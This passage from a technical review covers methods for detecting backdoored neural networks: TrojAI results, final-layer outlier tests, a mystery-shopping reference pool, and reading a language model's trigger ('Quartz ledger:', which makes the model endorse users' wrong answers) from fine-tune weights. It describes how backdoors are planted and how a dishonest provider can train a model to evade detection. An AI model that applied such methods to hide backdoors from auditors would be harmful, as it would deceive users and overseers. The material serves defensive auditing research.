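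Huster and colleagues address this by sorting the values in each tensor. In the example, both versions of the layer become (0.2, 0.9). A sorted tensor describes the distribution of the weights in detail, from the smallest through the median to the largest. Sorting discards all information about which units connect to which, but the result stays the same however the units are reordered.

They tested sorting on the fine-tuned models of Round 11 and on models from the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, a separate contest whose models all started from random weights. The table gives the AUC.

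| Models | Starting weights | Unsorted | Sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, small convolutional network | Random | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | Random | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | Random | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Road signs (GTSRB), vision transformer | Random | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| Round 11, MobileNet | Pre-trained | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Round 11, ResNet | Pre-trained | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Round 11, vision transformer | Pre-trained | 0.98 | 0.81 |

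Sorting the weights made detection work for three of the four groups of models trained from random starts, but it lowered the AUC for fine-tuned models, where the positions of the weights carry useful information. The size of that loss is uncertain, because the sorted and unsorted versions both scored 0.99 on NIST's hidden Round 11 models. The unsorted version can also work on models trained from random starts, and it perfectly separated clean from backdoored models in both the CIFAR-100 group and the Round 14 agents.

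In another experiment, Huster and colleagues tested whether a pool of models with one trigger can help detect a different trigger. They trained 400 classifiers of clothing photographs from random weights, some clean and some backdoored with either a faint watermark or a checkerboard as the trigger. They fitted the detector to clean models and models with one trigger, then tested it on other clean models and models with the other trigger. Across two architectures and both directions, the AUC was between 0.83 and 1.00 with sorting and between 0.45 and 0.63 without it. However, the clean models used for fitting and testing came from the same source, so the mismatch was limited to the backdoored models.

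### Mismatched pools, small pools and large networks

In Round 13, the evaluators gave the training and test models different distributions and different triggers. This was the closest TrojAI came to the position of an auditor whose reference models do not match the suspect. Huster and colleagues' linear classifier did no better than chance. Its cross-entropy was 1.14, compared with 0.69 for a detector that always answers 50%, so it was often confidently wrong. According to Huster and colleagues, only one competing technique had an AUC above 0.8, and it searched the suspect for a trigger, as Neural Cleanse does. Another weight-based detector in the final report, which uses summary statistics of each layer, reached an AUC of 0.75, so the weights did contain some signal.

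Detection was also worse when the pool of labelled models was small. Round 9 combined three language tasks with three architectures and provided 210 labelled models, or about 23 for each of the nine classifiers, many of which performed poorly. After NIST released its test models, Huster and colleagues added them to the pool and scored the detector on the holdout set. Every classifier then had an AUC of at least 0.6, with an average of 0.77. Huster and colleagues conclude that the method generally needs about 50 labelled models.

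The way the weights are selected helps to explain this number. Suppose a network has ten million weights and none of them reveals anything about backdoors. In a pool of 60 clean and 60 backdoored models, about a thousand of those weights would have an AUC above 0.7 or below 0.3 by chance. In a pool of 23 models, about a thousand would be above 0.94 or below 0.06. Picking the best thousand weights from a small pool can therefore fill the classifier with weights that have extreme AUCs only by chance, and the informative weights are hard to distinguish from them.

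Larger networks make this worse, since they have more weights to choose from. Reese and colleagues also explain that a large network can learn a backdoor by changing many weights slightly, while a small one must change individual weights a lot. Detection is hardest when a network is far larger than its task requires, because its spare weights already vary for no particular reason. In an experiment that kept the dataset and trigger type fixed, detection accuracy fell as the models grew. In Round 9, Huster and colleagues' classifier likewise did better on the simpler Electra and DistilBERT networks than on RoBERTa in question answering, the hardest task.

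The evidence doesn't separate the effect of model size from that of the number of reference models. Reese and colleagues caution that larger models yield more features, which require more reference models, and that different architectures are not strictly comparable. The programme's largest models also came with some of its smallest reference pools, such as 12 labelled models in the first round on large language models. Weight comparison can still work on large models if they share a starting point. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) reports perfect separation of clean and poisoned adapters, which are small sets of added weights, for three families of language models.

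### Comparing the classes of a single model

One line of work within TrojAI tries to avoid using a reference pool. *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (Fields, Samragh and colleagues, 2021) examines only the final layer of an image classifier, which has one row of weights for each class. The score for a class is the dot product of its row and the features the rest of the network extracts from the image. In most common designs, these features are never negative.

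During training, each example raises the weights in its labelled class's row in proportion to its features, and lowers the weights in the other rows. For an ordinary class, the increases come only from pictures of that class. For a backdoor's target class, they also come from the triggered pictures, which are drawn from every class and keep most of their original features. The target row is therefore raised by the features of all classes, and its average weight should be unusually high.

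To measure this, Fields and colleagues use a statistic from Dixon's Q-test, a classical test for a single outlier in a small sample. They average the weights in each row and compute

*Q* = (largest average − second largest) / (largest average − smallest).

If the row averages of a four-class model are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.09, *Q* is 0.06/0.08, or 0.75. The other three classes serve as the clean baseline for the suspicious one, and they share its architecture, data source, training recipe and random seed.

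On 174 backdoored and 502 clean TrojAI models, a threshold of 0.38 missed 2% of the backdoors that used a coloured polygon as the trigger and flagged 3.8% of the clean models. For triggers that apply a colour filter to the whole image, the paper gives conflicting miss rates at a false positive rate of 9%, with 2% in the text and 16.3% in the table of thresholds. More heavily poisoned models tended to have a higher *Q*, so stronger attacks are easier to detect.

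Standard tables for Dixon's test supply a threshold without any other models. For eight classes, a *Q* above 0.468 indicates an outlier at 90% confidence. But Reese and colleagues point out that the natural variation between rows depends on the architecture and the dataset, so a reference pool of labelled models gives a better threshold. Like CBD's guarantee, the argument also requires a trigger that works on every class. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) continues this approach with more indicators from the final layer, including the size of a class's weights and its bias term.

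### Detectors that fitted their reference pools too closely

TrojAI's design let the evaluators measure how much detectors depended on their pools of reference models. They took detectors that teams had built for three image-classification rounds (2, 3 and 4) and ran each one on the models from all three. Most did well only on models from the round they were built for. The ARM-UCSD team's Round 3 detectors, for example, worked well on Round 3 models but poorly on those from Rounds 2 and 4. The Perspecta-PurdueRutgers team's Round 2 detectors failed on Round 4 models, but by Round 4 the team had detectors that also did well on Round 2 models and reasonably well on Round 3 models.

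Overfitting occurred within rounds too. In Round 4, three early submissions by the same team scored very well on the labelled models but poorly on the hidden ones. The team's next submission did worse on the labelled models but better on the hidden ones, and met the round's target. The evaluators found no sign that teams had tuned their detectors to the test set through repeated submissions, since their test scores were not much better than their holdout scores.

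Reese and colleagues also studied which properties of a model affect a detector's accuracy. Many detectors were robust to changes in architecture and source dataset, but extremely sensitive to the learning rate, the number of epochs, the model's accuracy and the trigger. An auditor can usually identify a suspect model's architecture from its weights, but the learning rate and number of epochs are much harder to recover, and both are part of the training recipe the auditor has to imitate. The analysis could cover only a tiny fraction of the possible settings. In Round 4, about 300 models represented some 900 million combinations.

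Detector performance can also depend on the strength of the backdoors in the pool. TrojAI's official models had backdoors that worked almost every time, but the evaluators also had leftover models with weaker ones. On question-answering models, detectors built for strong backdoors lost less than 0.05 of AUC in the median case when tested on the weaker ones. On large language models, four detectors that had separated the official test set perfectly gave very different results, and the worst did about as well as guessing. That comparison used only 12 weakly backdoored models.

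### "Natural" Trojans

Even a well-matched pool contains clean models that behave as if they had a backdoor. For example, a classifier whose training images show cows mostly on grass may treat grass as evidence of a cow. Anyone who discovers this can exploit it much like a trigger, though no one planted it. The programme's final report calls such weaknesses natural Trojans or, since the word Trojan implies intent, natural vulnerabilities.

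To estimate how common these weaknesses are, the evaluators took the best detector from each team and looked for clean models that at least half of the detectors misjudged. They called these models candidates, because a false alarm doesn't prove that a weakness exists. In nine of the first 12 rounds, candidates made up between 4% and 14% of the clean test models. The other three rounds had only one or two each. Across all 12 rounds, 126 of the 1,730 clean models (7%) were candidates.

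The evaluators then looked for traits the candidates shared by comparing their training settings with those of 10,000 random groups of the same size. Candidates tended to have had more adversarial training, which hardens models against crafted inputs and which the evaluators had introduced partly to keep false alarms down. In Round 5, half of the candidates came from just one of the 11 datasets in use, a collection of grocery reviews. Many other models with the same settings caused no false alarms, so these settings at most raise the risk of one. But an honest supplier's settings can differ from an auditor's in these ways.

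In a more direct test, the evaluators searched road-sign models from Round 11 for natural vulnerabilities by optimising small patches to cause consistent misclassification, as a trigger would. On backdoored models, the search sometimes rediscovered the planted trigger. With those cases excluded, the patches worked about equally well on clean and backdoored models, and generally less reliably than planted triggers, which almost never failed. The evaluators concluded that natural vulnerabilities did not appear to interfere with the programme's scores.

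That conclusion rests on Round 11, where only one of 108 clean models was a candidate. This was the lowest share of any round examined, so natural vulnerabilities could explain hardly any false alarms. The evaluators did not repeat the test on Round 5, where 36 of 252 clean models were candidates, and they left the correlation between a model's vulnerability and its false alarms to future work. The final report's closing chapter nevertheless states that natural vulnerabilities often led to false positives. The programme measured how often detectors misjudged clean models and showed that clean models can have exploitable weaknesses, but it did not establish how many of the misjudgements those weaknesses caused.

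If the link is real, it is a problem for any clean baseline, because shadow models that nobody has tampered with may still behave like backdoored ones. If a few of them have learned a shortcut and score as high as backdoored models, the auditor faces the same dilemma as with CBD's largest shadow values. Discarding them would fail an honest supplier whose model has learned a similar shortcut. A buyer may still have good reason to reject that model, since an attacker could exploit the shortcut, but its score is not evidence that anyone tampered with it.

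The training data determine how often this happens. Shadow models trained on the supplier's own data would probably learn many of the same shortcuts, so the auditor could see that they are normal for the task. An auditor with different data may get shadow models without these shortcuts, and the clean suspect would then differ from the whole pool as a backdoored model would be expected to.

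## The mystery-shopping proposal: a reference pool built from a known training recipe

MNTD and CBD trained their shadow models on much less data than was used for the suspect models, and in TrojAI's Round 13 the reference models did not match the hidden ones. Berta and colleagues remove most of this mismatch by having a consumer protection authority pose as an ordinary client and order a model from a company that trains models for others. The authority supplies the training data and either specifies the training recipe or finds out what it is. It then trains a reference pool on computers it trusts, using the same data and recipe, and compares the delivered model with the pool.

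European authorities already have legal powers of this kind. Under the consumer protection rules published on EUR-Lex (2025), national authorities must be able to buy goods and services under a cover identity and test them. *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) also lets authorities acquire product samples under a cover identity and reverse-engineer them. Under the AI Act, that regulation covers AI systems, and authorities may use this power remotely (European Commission, *Article 74*).

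### Backdoors made of ordinary pictures

The proposal targets semantic backdoors, which are triggered by what a picture shows rather than by a sticker or watermark that an attacker adds to it. In *Neural Network Semantic Backdoor Detection and Mitigation*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that labels green cars as frogs. They also trained a digit classifier to read an 8 on a blue background as a 3. The attack succeeded 98.3% of the time, and the model still classified 98.2% of clean inputs correctly.

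Berta and colleagues study backdoors triggered by pictures from outside the task. The provider adds a set *B* of unrelated pictures, all labelled as the target class, to the customer's dataset *D* and trains the model on *D* ∪ *B*. They trained one CIFAR-10 model this way to classify fruit and vegetables as horses. An attacker could also use landmarks, vegetation or styles of clothing. On CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, the attack success rate averaged 90%, and the backdoored models were as accurate on clean images as models without backdoors.

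Detectors that search for a trigger are poorly suited to such backdoors. Neural Cleanse and K-Arm look for an abnormally small trigger, but Sun and colleagues point out that a natural feature need not be small. CBD would probably perform poorly too, because adding a little noise to a picture of a ship does not turn it into a picture of fruit.

A semantic backdoor can still change how a model handles other inputs. When Berta and colleagues gave backdoored models unfamiliar pictures that were not part of the backdoor, the models often assigned many of them to the backdoor's target class. But clean models also assign unfamiliar pictures to some classes far more often than to others, so an auditor needs a baseline to recognise the effect.

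### Variation an honest provider cannot avoid

Even a provider that follows the recipe exactly will not deliver the same model that the authority trains. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) reports that models trained on three types of graphics card differed despite using the same software version, random seed and deterministic settings. Different cards add numbers in different orders, which slightly changes the rounding, and these differences can grow over a long training run.

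The authority therefore has to tolerate some variation, and a dishonest provider can try to hide a backdoor within it. Berta and colleagues measure the normal variation by training the clean models from different seeds. They keep the training recipe fixed because the customer specifies it in the order. An unexpected learning rate would therefore breach the customer's instructions, whereas in the earlier audits it would have been a setting the auditor failed to guess.

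Varying the random seed only approximates the variation in a real company's training, some of which comes from its hardware. Berta and colleagues trained all the suspect models themselves, so they did not test whether an honestly trained model from a commercial service would fall within the reference pool's range.

Another approach eliminates the variation. Srivastava and colleagues have the provider calculate at a higher precision than the final model needs, round the intermediate results, and record which way it rounded in doubtful cases. An auditor with a different card copies those decisions. This exactly reproduced the training of an image classifier with 23 million weights and a language model with 117 million. If the auditor gets a different result, they can search the saved checkpoints to find the step where the two runs diverged. The method could check any customer's model, whereas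 mystery shopping checks only the one the authority bought. But the provider has to keep and share these records, while a mystery shopper only needs it to accept the order.

### Median distance and Youden's J

The reference pool normally contains 14 clean models and 14 with semantic backdoors. To make a backdoored CIFAR-10 model, Berta and colleagues pick a target class at random and add to it all the pictures from a random group of related classes in CIFAR-100. For Imagenette, they add a random class from ImageNet. They exclude the unrelated class that clean models already assign most often to the target class, because it is nearly a natural backdoor.

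Let *M* be the set of clean models and *d* the distance between two models. The detection statistic for a model θ is

*s*(θ) = median of *d*(θ, θᵢ) over all θᵢ in *M* except θ itself.

Using the median means that one odd clean model in the pool has little influence on the score. Suppose the pool has four clean models, A to D, with these distances between them:

| | A | B | C | D | Median distance to the others |
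|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| B | 0.10 | – | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| C | 0.12 | 0.14 | – | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.18 | – | 0.20 |

Suppose also that four backdoored models have median distances of 0.18, 0.28, 0.34 and 0.39 from the clean ones. The authority now needs a threshold, and chooses the one with the highest value of Youden's J:

*J* = TPR − FPR.

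Guessing gives a *J* of 0 and perfect separation gives 1. With equal numbers of clean and backdoored models, the share of correct verdicts is (*J* + 1)/2.

| Threshold | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between 0.14 and 0.18 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0.75 |
| Between 0.18 and 0.20 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0.50 |
| Between 0.20 and 0.28 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0.75 |

Two ranges tie for the highest J. Berta and colleagues break such ties by choosing the range with the larger midpoint, so the threshold is 0.24. A suspect whose distances from the four clean models are 0.16, 0.21, 0.23 and 0.30 has a score of 0.22 and passes. It would have failed with a threshold of 0.16, the midpoint of the lower range. J weights the two error rates equally. An authority that expects to defend its accusations in court might prefer a rule that penalises false alarms more heavily, and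 the method works with any such rule.

The score uses only the clean models, but the threshold also depends on the backdoored ones. The authority must therefore train its own backdoored models, and its threshold may be wrong if the provider's backdoor is much harder to detect than theirs. With clean models alone, it could use a standard conformal *p*-value, but 14 models are too few to raise an alarm at the 5% level.

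### Five kinds of probe input

To measure the distance between two models, the authority gives both of them the same probe inputs, computes a distance for each input and combines the results into one number. Berta and colleagues compare five sets of probe inputs:

| Probe inputs | What they are |
|---|---|
| Training | Images from the training set |
| Test | Held-out images from the same task |
| Adversarial | Test images after ten small changes that increase the model's error |
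| Inverted | New images, generated from the model to resemble possible backdoor inputs |
| Random | Uniform noise |

The authority needs the suspect's weights to make the adversarial and inverted images, so those two sets would not suit a service that only answers queries.

Inverted images are the most elaborate. The aim is to find pictures that the model confidently assigns to a class even though they look unlike the class's ordinary members. For the horse class, the authority starts with a training image of a horse and records its features, the list of numbers *h* that the network computes just before its final layer. It then looks for a different list *ĥ* that minimises

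γ · cos(*h*, *ĥ*) − *p*(horse | *ĥ*),

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two lists and γ, set to 0.1, balances the two aims. The first term pushes *ĥ* away from the features of the real horse, while the second keeps the model confident that it has a horse. In the next step, the authority tunes a small generator network until it produces a picture with features close to *ĥ* that the model still classifies as a horse. The generator is there to make the pictures realistic. If the model gives the intended class a probability below 50%, the authority starts again from another training image. It makes ten pictures per class.

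For the model with the fruit backdoor, the pictures generated for the horse class looked like fruit. The authority had given the procedure no images of fruit, so the procedure can recover some features of an unknown backdoor. Clean models are unlikely to classify such pictures as horses, which increases the suspect's distance from the pool.

### Cosine distance between logits

A classifier's last layer gives each class a raw score, called a logit, and a further calculation turns the logits into probabilities. Berta and colleagues tried five ways to compare two models' outputs on a single input, and the most reliable was the cosine distance between their lists of logits, *z*₁ and *z*₂:

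1 − (*z*₁ · *z*₂) / (‖*z*₁‖ ‖*z*₂‖).

Logits show differences between models that almost disappear in their probabilities. Suppose one model gives three classes logits of 8, 2 and 0, and another gives them 8, 0 and 2. Both assign the first class a probability of 99.7%, and the cosine distance is about 0.000005 between their probabilities but 0.059 between their logits. Cosine distance also ignores scale. If one model's logits are all twice another's, the distance is zero, so a model does not count as different merely because it is more confident.

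The last choice is how to combine the distances for all the probe inputs. The standard deviation was more dependable than the mean, median or maximum, probably because a backdoor in one class has a large effect on a few inputs and little effect on the rest. For example, with 100 inverted images, ten for each of ten classes, the distance might be 0.1 for 90 of them and 0.9 for the ten from the target class. The median would still be 0.1, the same as if the backdoor had no effect. The mean would rise only from 0.1 to 0.18, while the standard deviation would rise from 0 to 0.24.

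### Results by dataset and architecture

Berta and colleagues tested each of the 28 models in a pool by treating it as the suspect and setting the threshold with the other 27. The table gives J for logit distances combined by standard deviation. With 28 models, a J of 0.86 means two wrong verdicts and 0.71 means four. They used two strengths of robust training, which is explained below.

| Models | Test | Adversarial | Inverted | Training | Random |
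|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| The same, robust (4/255) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| The same, robust (8/255) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| Imagenette, ResNet-18 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| The same, robust (4/255) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.29 |
| The same, robust (8/255) | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.43 |
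| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| CIFAR-10, ConvNeXt | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.21 | 0.93 | 0.36 |
| CIFAR-10, vision transformer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| Imagewoof (dog breeds), ResNet-18 | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| VGGFace2 (100 people), ResNet-18 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.71 | −0.43 |

Test images worked well as probe inputs on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette for every architecture tested, so the method does not need unusual probes when the provider makes no effort to evade it. But each architecture had its own reference pool, so these results don't show how well the method works when the suspect's architecture differs from the pool's.

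The two finer-grained datasets were harder. On VGGFace2, where the backdoor is an extra person the model should not know, the best set of probe inputs gave four wrong verdicts, and inverted images gave 13. Berta and colleagues suggest that the lack of robust training may explain why inverted images failed, but say this needs further study. The number of classes may matter too. With 100 classes, only one probe input in 100 belongs to the target class. In the example above, the standard deviation would then be 0.08 instead of 0.24, which is harder to distinguish from the differences between clean models. The backdoor images are also much more similar to those in the real task, since an unknown face resembles a known one more than fruit resembles a horse.

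The best probe inputs also varied by dataset: test images for Imagenette, adversarial images for Imagewoof and training images for VGGFace2. An authority can try all five sets of inputs on its own pool before it tests the suspect, because it knows which of its own models have backdoors. With only 28 models to test them on, though, it could easily pick a set that did well by luck.

Attacking every class at once made detection easier. When all ten CIFAR-10 classes had a semantic backdoor, J was 1.00 with every set except random noise. By contrast, CBD's guarantee excludes backdoors with several target classes, and BProm performed poorly on all-to-all backdoors.

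### Other detectors on the same models

Existing detectors did much worse on these semantic backdoors. K-Arm, which was good at finding patches and patterns, had a J of 0.36 on ordinary CIFAR-10 models and about 0 on the other five CIFAR-10 and Imagenette pools. DFTND classified every CIFAR-10 model as clean, and its highest score was 14.22, against an alarm threshold of 100. SCALE-UP, which Berta and colleagues adapted from a method for screening individual inputs, reached a J of at most 0.50, even though they chose its threshold using the test models' labels.

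Sun and colleagues designed SODA to detect semantic backdoors, but its J on CIFAR-10 was 0.07 on ordinary models, 0.14 at the lower level of robust training and 0.64 at the higher. The two papers use "semantic backdoor" differently, which may partly explain these scores. SODA looks for a pair of classes where the model mistakes one for the other, such as cars for frogs. A picture of fruit belongs to none of CIFAR-10's classes, so there is no such pair to find.

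The best alternative was ModelDiff, which measures how similar two models are. Its J was between 0.79 and 1.00 on CIFAR-10 and between 0.29 and 0.79 on Imagenette. Berta and colleagues replaced the logit distance with ModelDiff but kept their own reference pool. The only competitor that came close used the same clean models, which suggests that much of their method's success comes from the pool.

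### What robust training contributes

Since the authority writes the recipe, it can order a model that is easier to audit. Berta and colleagues recommend adversarial training, also called robust training. At each step, the training program searches for the small change to an image that most increases the model's error, then trains the model on the changed image. The limits 4/255 and 8/255 in the table are the largest changes allowed to any colour value, as fractions of the full range.

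Robust training does not prevent the backdoor. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* (2022) reports that the common form, which limits changes in this or a similar way, fails to stop patch backdoors, and the robust models in the mystery-shopping experiments also learned their semantic backdoors. Robust training helps with detection instead. With test images, J rose from 0.86 to 1.00 on CIFAR-10 at both levels. On Imagenette, it rose from 0.86 to 1.00 at the lower level but was 0.86 again at the higher one.

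Each of these gains amounts to two models out of 28. On CIFAR-10, the robust models also differed in more than their training method. They trained for longer and had a million extra computer-generated images, which made up 70% of each training batch. The number of images available for the backdoors also grew by a million. Imagenette had no extra images, so its results are better evidence for robust training itself, but the improvement appeared at only one of the two levels.

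Robust training may help because it makes clean models more alike, so that a backdoored one stands out more. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) gives this some support. After adversarial training, CIFAR-10 models with different architectures tended to ignore the same changes to their inputs. But Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, found that the predictions of more robust models agreed less on ordinary images and more on inverted ones. If greater similarity were the reason, robust training should have helped most with inverted images. In the mystery-shopping tests, it helped with test images but changed the result for inverted images by at most one model.

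The conflict is not conclusive. Klabunde and colleagues compared the labels and probabilities of models with different architectures, while the authority's pool has one architecture and uses logits. They also found that retraining the final layer alone made predictions more consistent, and so traced much of the disagreement to that layer. Robust training might instead increase the backdoor's effect, but Berta and colleagues offer no theory of why their method works, and their results do not distinguish between the two explanations.

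There is a better-understood reason to expect robust models to suit inversion. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) adjusted one picture until its features matched those of another. The result usually still looked like the first picture when they used an ordinary model, but came to resemble the second when they used a robust one, even if the second picture was from none of the classes the model had trained on. An inverted image from a robust model is therefore more likely to show something recognisable, such as fruit. The generator network may provide some of the same benefit for ordinary models, which would explain why inverted images did almost as well on them.

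### A provider who knows the test

Berta and colleagues also took the role of a provider that knows the detection method and trains its model to evade it. Test images, which had been the best choice in ordinary trials, then became much less reliable. Inverted images held up better, especially where the backdoor was best hidden.

The two kinds of probe input reveal different effects of a backdoor. Test images reveal only side effects, the small changes that learning about fruit makes to a model's answers about horses and ships. The authority can easily measure these across thousands of images if nobody tries to suppress them. But a provider does not need the side effects for its attack, and it has the customer's data, so it can check its model's behavior on similar images before delivery. Inverted images approximate the backdoor inputs themselves. A provider cannot make its model treat the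 backdoor inputs as a clean model would without giving up the backdoor.

To test a mixture of providers, Berta and colleagues assembled 25 clean and 25 backdoored Imagenette models, all with robust training. Fifteen of the backdoored models came from attempts at evasion, and they kept only those with an attack success rate of at least 25%. The authority's collection of 180 models also included ordinary and evasive backdoors. The table gives J for the full collection and the average over 500 random pools of 28 models drawn from it.

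| Probe inputs | Pools of 28 | Pool of 180 |
|---|---|---|
| Inverted | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Test | 0.39 | 0.48 |

A J of 0.72 means 43 correct verdicts out of 50, compared with 37 for test images. Universal Litmus Patterns, trained on the same 180 models, had a J of 0.28, though it was designed for fixed trigger patterns. Since J is TPR minus FPR, a J of 0.72 is compatible with any FPR from 0% to 28%, so there could still be an uncomfortable number of false alarms.

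The authority had an advantage in this trial because its pool contained the same kind of evasive model that the provider used. In a separate test, the only backdoors in its pool were ordinary ones, and the resulting threshold still worked well on evasive models when the probe inputs were inverted images. Neither test covers a better method of evasion, which Berta and colleagues acknowledge may exist.

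### How far 28 models can support a perfect score

A J of 1.00 on 28 models is strong evidence that the method does better than guessing, since the chance of guessing all 28 verdicts correctly is about one in 270 million. It is much weaker evidence that the method is nearly perfect. Berta and colleagues calculate that the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is 0.80, which corresponds to one wrong verdict in ten. The evidence on false alarms is weaker still because only 14 of the models are clean. Zero false alarms among 14 models is compatible with an FPR of up to 19% at the same confidence level.

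Choosing a threshold and testing it on the same models would bias the results. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* measured this bias. When researchers chose the best cut-off from a sample of 100 people, they overestimated the share of depressed patients it would detect by 6.4 percentage points on average. With 1,000 people, the overestimate was 1.8 points. The mystery-shopping experiments largely avoid this bias because they judge each model by a threshold set without using that model.

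A similar bias affects their choice of design. Berta and colleagues compared 100 versions of the detector, made from five sets of probe inputs, five distances and four ways to combine them, on the same four pools before choosing one distance and one way of combining. If all 100 versions had a true accuracy of 90% and made their errors independently, about five would score perfectly on a given pool by luck. Their errors are not independent because the versions share the same models, but the best of 100 will still tend to look more accurate than it is.

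Results from pools not used to make this choice are therefore more informative. With test images, J averaged 0.93 on the four pools used for the selection and 0.81 on the other seven in the results table. Imagewoof and VGGFace2 account for the whole drop. The remaining five pools, which use CIFAR-10 or Imagenette with a different architecture or level of robust training, averaged 0.94. The chosen design thus carries over well to new architectures, but its performance on a new dataset is uncertain.

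A larger pool would not obviously improve detection. Berta and colleagues trained 50 clean and 50 backdoored models on Imagenette, set aside ten of each as suspects, and drew 500 random pools of each size from the rest. Adding models beyond the smallest pool sizes did not significantly improve the best average J.

### Cost, corner-cutting and private data

Berta and colleagues estimate that the method takes about 100 times as much computation as training a single model. Robust training at the 4/255 level takes three extra steps per batch to find the worst change to each image, so each model needs roughly four times the usual computation, and the pool of 28 models needs roughly 112 times. The authority trains the pool only once per task and can then use it to test any number of providers, as long as none of them learns which task it is.

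Secrecy matters because a provider that suspects an inspection can deliver a clean model. Berta and colleagues expect authorities to place orders through subcontractors, who should know they are taking part in an inspection. They also recommend announcing publicly that such inspections take place. A passed test covers only the model the authority bought, so the benefit to other customers depends on providers not knowing which orders are inspections.

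A failed test does not prove that the model has a backdoor. A provider might save money by training for fewer epochs than agreed, or carelessly ignore an instruction, and Berta and colleagues warn that their method could easily flag the resulting model. They argue that this is not necessarily a flaw, since customers lose out in those cases as well. That is reasonable for an authority checking whether the provider kept to the order. But planting a backdoor is a far more serious accusation than stopping early, and a model's distance from the pool does not distinguish a backdoor from shortened training. The experiments include no clean models with shortened training, so it is unknown how short the training must be to cause an alarm.

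Records of the training process could help settle such a case. In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) have the provider save checkpoints and commit to them before it learns which parts of the run an auditor will repeat. The auditor compares the provider's gradients (the calculated directions in which the weights should change) with its own. As with a clean-only pool, the threshold comes entirely from honest runs, here on different graphics cards. The method detected every tested case of skipped data, outdated updates and reduced precision. With a fixed training configuration, it rejected fewer than 0.5% of honest results. It also identifies the stretch of training where the deviation occurred, which a distance between finished models cannot do.

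Mystery shopping requires the authority to hold the training data, so it cannot be used on a model that a provider built from private data. A buyer of a fine-tuned language model often lacks the training recipe as well. For AI systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, the European Commission text gives authorities full access to the training, validation and testing data where their tasks require it, which could make a reference pool possible for some finished products. But the authority would then depend on data supplied by the company under investigation. If those data still contained the poisoned examples, the supposedly clean models would learn the same backdoor, and the suspect model would look normal beside them.

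## Clean fine-tunes as a baseline for a language model

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) applies the same comparison to generative language models, which write text instead of choosing from a fixed set of classes. The auditor compares the suspect's weights with those of a few clean fine-tunes of the same base model and tries to read the trigger phrase from the differences. The paper matters here mainly because one experiment measured what happens to clean models when the clean references use a different training recipe, which the tests of CBD, BProm and the mystery-shopping pool did not cover.

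### The "Quartz ledger" backdoor

Khilar fine-tuned small open models to answer questions about capital cities. Some questions included a wrong guess by the user, such as "What is the capital of Peru? I think the answer is Quito." A clean model should still answer Lima. In the backdoored version, one training prompt in eight began with the trigger phrase "Quartz ledger:", and the answer to those prompts always agreed with the user. This backdoor has no target class, because its output depends on the question. The backdoored model repeated the user's wrong guess on nearly all triggered prompts and answered about 88% of ordinary prompts correctly.

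The training data also contain decoy prefixes, such as "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:", which always come with honest answers. They prevent a method from succeeding merely by noticing that some prefix was special.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Quartz ledger:" becomes four tokens: "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and the colon. The main model in the experiments, SmolLM2-360M, has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. The auditor ranks all of them by how strongly the weights indicate that each belongs to a trigger. To do this, the auditor needs the suspect's weights, the base model and some clean fine-tunes, but doesn't need poisoned examples or have to run the suspect.

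### A score for each token

For each weight matrix, let *D* be the change that fine-tuning made, meaning the fine-tuned weights minus those of the trusted base model. The auditor sets aside one clean fine-tune as a reference and computes

Δ = *D*(suspect) − *D*(reference).

The base weights cancel out here, so subtracting them helps only if the auditor also rescales the changes. The same is true for Huster and colleagues' classifiers.

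The next step measures how strongly Δ acts on each token. The auditor runs the base model on five neutral openings, such as "In the year", each followed by token *k*, and records the average input *x*(*k*) that a given layer receives. The token's score at that layer is

σ(*k*) = average of ‖Δ*x*(*k*)‖ over the matrices that read this input.

A high score means the suspect's fine-tuning changed the layer's response to that token in a different way than the reference's fine-tuning did. Khilar scans five early layers and scores two groups of matrices in each, so every token gets ten scores. Running the base model on the whole vocabulary takes less than 15 minutes on one graphics card, and the auditor can reuse the results for every suspect.

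### Standardising against clean models

Raw scores are a poor guide to what is unusual about a suspect model because much of a token's score comes from the base model, which responds strongly to some tokens regardless of the fine-tuning data. When Khilar scored all tokens for two unrelated clean fine-tunes, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.78, so one model's scores account for about 61% of the variation in the other's.

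The auditor therefore needs to know each token's normal score. With five clean fine-tunes there are ten possible pairs, and the auditor computes the token's score for the difference between the two models in each pair. If μ(*k*) and *s*(*k*) are the mean and standard deviation of those ten scores, the standardised score is

*z*(*k*) = (σ(*k*) − μ(*k*)) / *s*(*k*).

The numbers in this example are invented:

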